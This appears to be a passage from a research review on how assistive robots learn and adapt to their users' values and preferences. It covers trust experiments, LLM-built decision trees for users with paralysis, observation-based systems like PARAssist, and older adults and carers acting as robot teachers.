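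None of these studies involved a person teaching a physical robot, so they don't settle whether explanations improve teaching. The closest evidence comes from Merker and colleagues, whose explanations clearly shifted teachers' attention but less clearly improved their demonstrations. It is safer to judge an explanation by how well the teacher teaches next than by how highly the teacher rates it.

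### Alignment in both directions

While a robot learns what its teacher values, the teacher has to work out what the robot currently believes. In Fisac and colleagues' simulation, the cook already knew this. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems together in *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment*. A person supervised a group of simulated scout robots with several competing goals. The robots used the person's feedback to infer how much each goal mattered and explained their decisions, while the person formed a view of what the robots thought mattered.

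The researchers could therefore measure two gaps, one between the robots' estimate and the person's values, and the other between the person's estimate and what the robots were actually pursuing. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports that both the robots and the person learned. Both gaps matter in the coffee table example. If the arm has learned to protect the laptop but the user doesn't know it, the user will keep correcting the arm unnecessarily. However, the person in Yuan's game had a definite set of values to convey, so the game didn't test people who were still deciding what they valued.

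Bhat and Shi asked whether users trust a robot more, or the team performs better, when the robot adopts the user's values. In their simulation, a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a software agent recommends either entering at once or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot. Entering at once risks the soldier's health, and waiting takes time, so the best choice depends on how a person weighs health against time.

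Each participant completed three missions, one with each type of agent. The first agent assumed that the person shared its own weights. The second learned the person's weights but used them only to predict the person's behaviour. The third learned them and also adopted them as its own. In the first experiment, the learning agents started with a good guess, based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, they started with no information about the person. The table leaves out the second type of agent, whose results were close to those of the first:

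| Measure | Good starting guess: own weights | Good starting guess: adopts the person's | No information: own weights | No information: adopts the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
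| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

With a good starting guess, adapting made almost no difference, except that the 30 participants were less willing to rely on the agent that adapted. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. Without that guess, the 24 participants trusted the adapting agent much more, accepted more of its advice and found the work less frustrating. They also thought the team had performed better, but the measured difference in performance was not statistically significant in either experiment.

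The agent that kept its own weights never learned, so a different starting guess for learning shouldn't have affected it. Yet average trust in it was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, probably because its fixed weights were much closer to what people wanted in the first. If so, the results show that people trust an agent that shares their values, however it came to share them. Adapting helped when the agent would otherwise have had the wrong values, but did little when the designer had already got them roughly right.

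For an assistive robot, this suggests starting with defaults that suit most people and adapting where users differ. The experiments were a favourable test of defaults, since all 54 participants were students at one university and most cared more about health than time. A robot that helps with exercise after an injury would have more difficulty predicting how much pain a person will accept for a faster recovery.

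Trust also changes what a robot can learn from its user. Bhat and Shi assume that a person either follows the advice out of trust or decides independently, in which case they choose by the Boltzmann formula:

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) · q

Here t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would have chosen the recommended option without advice. Suppose one user's values give q = 0.8 and another's give q = 0.2. If trust is 0.2, they accept the advice 84% and 36% of the time, respectively, so an acceptance is useful evidence of which user the robot is dealing with. If trust is 0.9, they accept it 98% and 92% of the time, and an acceptance provides almost no evidence. A refusal is four times as likely from the second user at either level of trust. In this model, it takes 22 acceptances to cancel out the evidence of one refusal when trust is 0.9, but only two when trust is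 0.2.

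## Studies with the people assistive robots are meant for

Most of the teachers in the studies so far could take hold of a robot arm and move it. The eight people who found hand-guiding easiest in the study by Vanc and colleagues were all 40 or younger. Many people who need an assistive robot can't teach it that way. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) point out in *PARAssist* that showing a robot a preference may require doing the task, which is hard for older adults with limited mobility. Researchers who work with these users have therefore looked for input that takes less movement, or for someone else to provide it.

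### Asking ten adults with paralysis

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them. The participants' average age was 45. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48 points out of 91 for movement and self-care, and close to full marks for communication and thinking. The robot, a Stretch 3 with an arm on a wheeled base, fetched objects in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen and set them down near the user. Participants gave preferences for its speed, how often it announced its actions, and how far away it stopped.

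Participants judged the robot from recorded videos, shot from the user's viewpoint and from overhead. In the videos, the robot drove and communicated by itself, but a person operated its arm remotely. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people formed much the same opinions of robots doing simple tasks whether they watched them on video or in person. That may hold for the robot's announcements, but it is less certain for the distance it keeps, because a robot on video can't collide with a viewer's wheelchair.

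Each participant gave preferences in three ways, in varying order:

| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed answers | 4 min 10 s | all |
| Choosing between pairs of robot settings | stopped at 30 min | about 41 of 153 pairs |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | all |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Eighteen options form 153 pairs, and *label ranking*, the method used, treats each pair as a separate question in case people's preferences are circular (for example, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). A Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are not circular. If it also describes each option by a few weights for speed, distance and announcements, one answer gives information about many other pairs. The rational model therefore saves the user a great deal of work, but it misrepresents anyone whose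 preferences really are circular.

Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods that pick only the most informative questions are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test such a method. Their result is stronger evidence against exhaustive comparison, which few roboticists would now use, than against comparison in general.

Participants rated free comments as less of a burden than comparisons on every part of a standard workload scale. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction significant but report no statistical test. The questionnaire took two minutes less than commenting, and although comments scored better for mental and physical demand, they scored slightly worse for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues trace the worse scores to one person who was worn out after coming straight from the 30 minutes of comparisons. Without that person, comments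 score better on effort and frustration too, so ten participants are too few to settle which method is easier. The better argument for comments is that someone has to write a new questionnaire for each new thing a robot can do, while users can comment on whatever bothers them, at any length (comments in the study ran from 4 to 226 words).

### From a comment to a decision tree

A comment like "that scared me, it's too fast!" leaves open when the robot should slow down and what was frightening about the speed. In early pilots, a language model that turned comments straight into rules made serious logical errors. Shankar and colleagues therefore added a step based on the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing what a person can do, in what surroundings and with what habits. The process works like this:

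1. An interview records the person's diagnosis, mobility aids and way of using a computer.
2. For each phase of the task, such as picking up a plate, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) sorts the background and comments into the framework's categories. It files a remark about feeling unsafe under the person's values and beliefs, for instance.
3. The model writes a default for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each.
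4. It converts these into one tree of yes-or-no questions per setting.
5. The system does all this ten times. A different model, GPT-5.1, marks the trees down for structural faults, such as a question that tests two things at once or a branch without an ending. The system keeps the set with the best marks, and if none is faultless it calls for a human reviewer.

In the paper's example, a person who has had a stroke dislikes the robot entering their personal space. Under the tree's rules, the robot keeps a medium distance by default and stays further away if it is approaching the person's side.

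The same request can come from different needs. One person may want a slow robot because they need time to turn their wheelchair, and another because fast machines frighten them. The written reason helps the model choose a sensible rule and helps a therapist check it, but the robot runs only the tree, which doesn't include the reason.

The automatic check by GPT-5.1 is also limited. By design, it does not cover whether a tree makes clinical sense, so a tree that brought the robot closer to a frightened person would get full marks if its questions were well formed. People have to judge whether a rule suits the person. When the researchers deliberately damaged trees to produce 360 faulty policies, GPT-5.1 scored the damage correctly 97% of the time.

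### What the therapists and users judged

Two experts compared the model's 42 conclusions about the participants with the finished trees and found that the trees reflected all of them correctly. Three occupational therapists then judged whether the conclusions made sense, rating the model's reasoning on a five-point scale. Afterwards, they rated whether the trees avoided risks and matched what each person had said.

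The paper's headline figures for these ratings, 93.3% for the reasoning and 90% for the trees, are the share of cases in which all three therapists' marks fell within one point of each other. They measure agreement rather than approval, since three therapists who all gave a dangerous policy the lowest mark would also count as agreeing. The therapists' objections are better evidence that they approved, because the objections were minor. They found some misused terminology, such as counting a feature of the robot's hardware as part of the environment. They also wanted the system to anticipate needs from a diagnosis, before the person complained, and to make fewer announcements as the person got used to the robot.

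The participants reviewed the policies made from their comments, found the settings appropriate and were willing to use the robot. None of them had seen a robot follow these policies. Testing the policies on a physical robot during real activities and comparing them with policies learned from the questionnaire or the pairs are still future work.

Shankar and colleagues also left out feeding and direct handovers, where a robot has to come within reach of the person's face or hands. Their method would be harder to use for feeding, because a rule about how far away to stop is of little use when the fork has to enter the person's mouth, and the person can't comment on its speed while it is there. One extension the researchers propose, software that reads discomfort from facial expressions, would be more useful for feeding than for fetching a plate.

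### Watching instead of asking

PARAssist, the system by Aliasghari and Nejat, asks for even less. It watches a person through cameras and microphones and notes which tasks they do alone and which they ask the robot to do. A vision-language model estimates what each task demands, for instance in mobility or memory, and a classifier learns which demands go with requests for help. When the person makes a vague request, the robot lists possible tasks and scores each one:

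overall score = relevance to the situation × estimated preference for help

Suppose a woman who often asks the robot to lift things, but seldom asks it to remember things, says "help me with lunch". Reading out the recipe might have a relevance of 0.9 and a preference of 0.3, for a score of 0.27. Fetching a heavy pan might have a relevance of 0.7 and a preference of 0.9, for a score of 0.63. The robot suggests fetching the pan and can add that this would save her from lifting, but she still makes the choice.

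The method avoids both demonstrations and questionnaires, but it relies on the strong assumption that people do for themselves what they don't want help with. If a man struggles to make his own coffee because he finds the robot slow, the robot will infer that he enjoys making it. If he has given up baking because he can't lift the tray, he neither bakes nor asks for help, so the robot has no example to learn from and can't tell that he misses it. In both cases the robot mistakes a limit on the person's options for a preference, as it did with the person whose tremor ruled out the detour around the laptop.

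### Older adults as teachers

In *Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues (2024) compared older and younger adults who had no trouble demonstrating tasks to a robot. The older adults judged the robot's performance significantly more harshly and found the teaching process less usable.

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) found that older adults lost less trust than younger adults did when physically assistive robots made errors. Older adults also tended to judge the robot by things unrelated to its performance. This is compatible with the finding by Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, since a person can think a robot did badly and still trust it. The participants' roles also differed, because people in that study were judging the result of their own teaching.

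A harsh critic is a small problem for a robot that learns from ratings, because the robot can limit its comparisons to ratings from the same person. People who keep trusting the robot after it makes errors are a bigger problem because, as in Bhat and Shi's model, the robot learns little from their acceptance.

Poor usability can also distort what a robot learns, since someone who presses the wrong button looks like a careless teacher. In *Interface Design for Learning from Demonstration with Older Adults*, Seelam, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues therefore tested the controls for moving and recording a robot with older adults before carrying out a full teaching study. Teachers also need to know why a robot failed. Botti's doctoral thesis from the same line of research, *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (2024), presents a method for this called LIFI. When a user steps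 in to stop a mistake, the robot names a feature that represents how it understands the failure, then updates its policy. At the coffee table, it might name the distance to the laptop, and a user who had stepped in because of the cat would know that the robot had misunderstood.

However, age is a poor guide to what a person can do with a robot. In *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots* (2021), 14 people aged 62 to 82 used a screen to instruct a robot arm that set a table. All were healthy, had no physical disability and travelled to the laboratory by themselves. The researchers had programmed the arm's tasks in advance, so participants did not teach it anything new. Results from such a group may not apply to a frail person of the same age, or to a 30-year-old with a spinal cord injury.

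A robot that learns at home makes mistakes in front of the person who will depend on it. In *Do People Trust Robots that Learn in the Home?*, Moorman and Gombolay (2022) noted that robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to the humanoid Pepper already do some of their learning in front of users. Researchers didn't understand how this affects people, so they proposed a study. In the experiment that followed, described in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues compare learning methods that involve the user to increasing degrees. The robot downloads a skill, learns it by trial and error with or without the user's input, or learns it from the user's demonstration. The experiment includes care partners as a separate group because they may judge a learning robot differently from the general public.

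### Carers as teachers

If the person who needs help can't demonstrate a task, a carer often can. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for the most realistic test of this covered so far in this report, but there are no results yet. The teachers will be nurses, doctors and therapists who care for older adults, along with relatives, friends and neighbours who see an older person at least once a month. None will have a background in robotics or computer science. They will guide a pair of robot arms by hand in the Aware Home, a Georgia Institute of Technology research house.

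One group will make three visits, and the other will skip the first. On that first visit, participants will try to divide tasks into reusable steps and then watch videos of how an expert does it. This kind of training grew out of the potted-plant experiments. On the remaining visits, both groups will get automatic feedback instead of an expert's advice. A language model will comment on their plans, and an augmented-reality display will show how the robot would act if the objects were arranged differently. The robot will also independently replay what it has learned, using a method that can learn from a few demonstrations and adjust when objects move.

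The researchers will also measure how well people understand what they have taught:

gap = |robot's actual performance − performance the person perceives|

If a carer thinks the robot can do 80% of a task when it can do 50%, the gap between the carer's estimate and the robot's ability is 0.3. At home, that carer might leave the robot alone with someone too soon.

On the last visit, participants will invent their own tasks, which few of the earlier experiments allowed. One weakness is that the trained group will practise in eleven settings and the other group in eight. Each setting has six tasks, so any advantage for the trained group could come from the 18 extra tasks instead of the training. The researchers plan to adjust statistically for the difference in practice. A carer's demonstration also shows how the carer thinks lunch should be served, which may not be how the person eating it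 wants it served.

Carers can also teach a robot without touching it. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking robot that helps people with dementia recall their lives. Relatives and carers enter life stories, photographs and details of the person's condition into an online portal. The robot then holds the conversation by itself, adapting to the person's apparent mood, so the carer doesn't have to be there. The first field trial exposed long delays and trouble with taking turns, which a laboratory test with volunteers willing to wait could easily have missed. After a redesign, the robot answered in under six seconds, and participants and carers gave positive feedback. For this task, facts about a person's life, such as having worked on the railways, are more useful than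 demonstrations, and a relative only has to enter them once.

### Preferences that change

The preferences that all these methods learn can go out of date. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that asking people about imagined situations misses preferences that change because of the collaboration. Someone might tell a researcher that the robot should put away all the dishes, then discover in the kitchen that they would rather handle the glasses themselves.

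Newman instead has the robot learn from what people do during the task. In one of his examples, a robot puts a dish in the wrong place, the person moves it, and the robot infers that blue things go on the bottom shelf. A large model trained on many users makes the first guess, and a small linear model adjusts it after each correction. In Newman's tests, the combination started as well as the large model and adapted as fast as the linear one. On the longer tasks, a linear model without the large model's first guess was still behind after 20 rounds.

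This supports continual correction within a task. There is less evidence for the slower changes that come with age and illness, which researchers mostly assume. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, for instance, assume that people's needs, preferences and homes change over time. The therapists who wanted the kitchen robot to announce less as its user relaxed were also predicting a change, based on their experience with patients.

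To allow for such changes, PARAssist learns only from recent days. If it uses the last 30 days, then ten days after its user breaks a wrist, two-thirds of those days are still from before the injury, when she lifted her own pans. With a three-day window it would adapt sooner, but one weekend when visitors did all the cooking could change its estimate of what she wants. Telling the robot about the wrist would be quicker than relying on either window.

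### Help that leaves the person something to do

Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, asked older people, carers and healthcare professionals what they wanted from robots that had not yet been built. They held seven workshops around the UK in 2022. They report 61 participants, but fewer individuals took part, because that figure counts attendances and some people came to more than one session. The imagined robots included one that suggested activities, one that guided people through recipes and one that steadied them on the stairs.

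Several requests raised issues that experiments with robot arms seldom address. People had moved to smaller homes and worried about space, electricity bills and tripping over the robot. They accepted that robots would fail but wanted them to fail safely. For example, the stair robot should call for help if it broke down. They also wanted robots to understand regional speech, and they worried about privacy and scams. They accepted monitoring if it suited the user's needs, a condition that any system like PARAssist would have to meet.

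They also wanted the robot to adapt to its user, with the user in charge. Higgins and colleagues concluded from the workshops that a robot's autonomy should be adjustable, because relying too much on the robot may make a person frailer. The recipe robot could do more of the cooking when its user was unwell and less once they recovered. A robot that learned only from requests might keep doing the extra cooking, since a person used to being served has no reason to ask for less.

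None of the participants wanted to use an imagined robot that helped with going to the toilet, although most agreed it could be useful to people with greater needs. A robot should be careful about treating such a refusal as permanent, because the person may feel differently when the alternative is asking a daughter for help.

Family carers of people with dementia made a similar point about letting people do some tasks themselves. In Downs's student poster, *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, one carer hoped a home robot would give a man the "satisfaction of being able to do things on his own". A reward function that counted finished tasks would leave this out and score a robot that made his sandwich in two minutes higher than one that let him spend ten minutes making it himself.

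Staying in charge takes effort, though, and a person exhausted by half an hour of questions can't approve every movement a robot makes. The person could instead agree to a few readable rules in advance, hear what the robot is about to do, and stop it with a word. The trees that Shankar and colleagues produced would suit this arrangement, since they already control how often the robot announces its actions. But all ten participants could speak or type. Someone who can do neither would need another way to stop the robot, one they can still use when tired.
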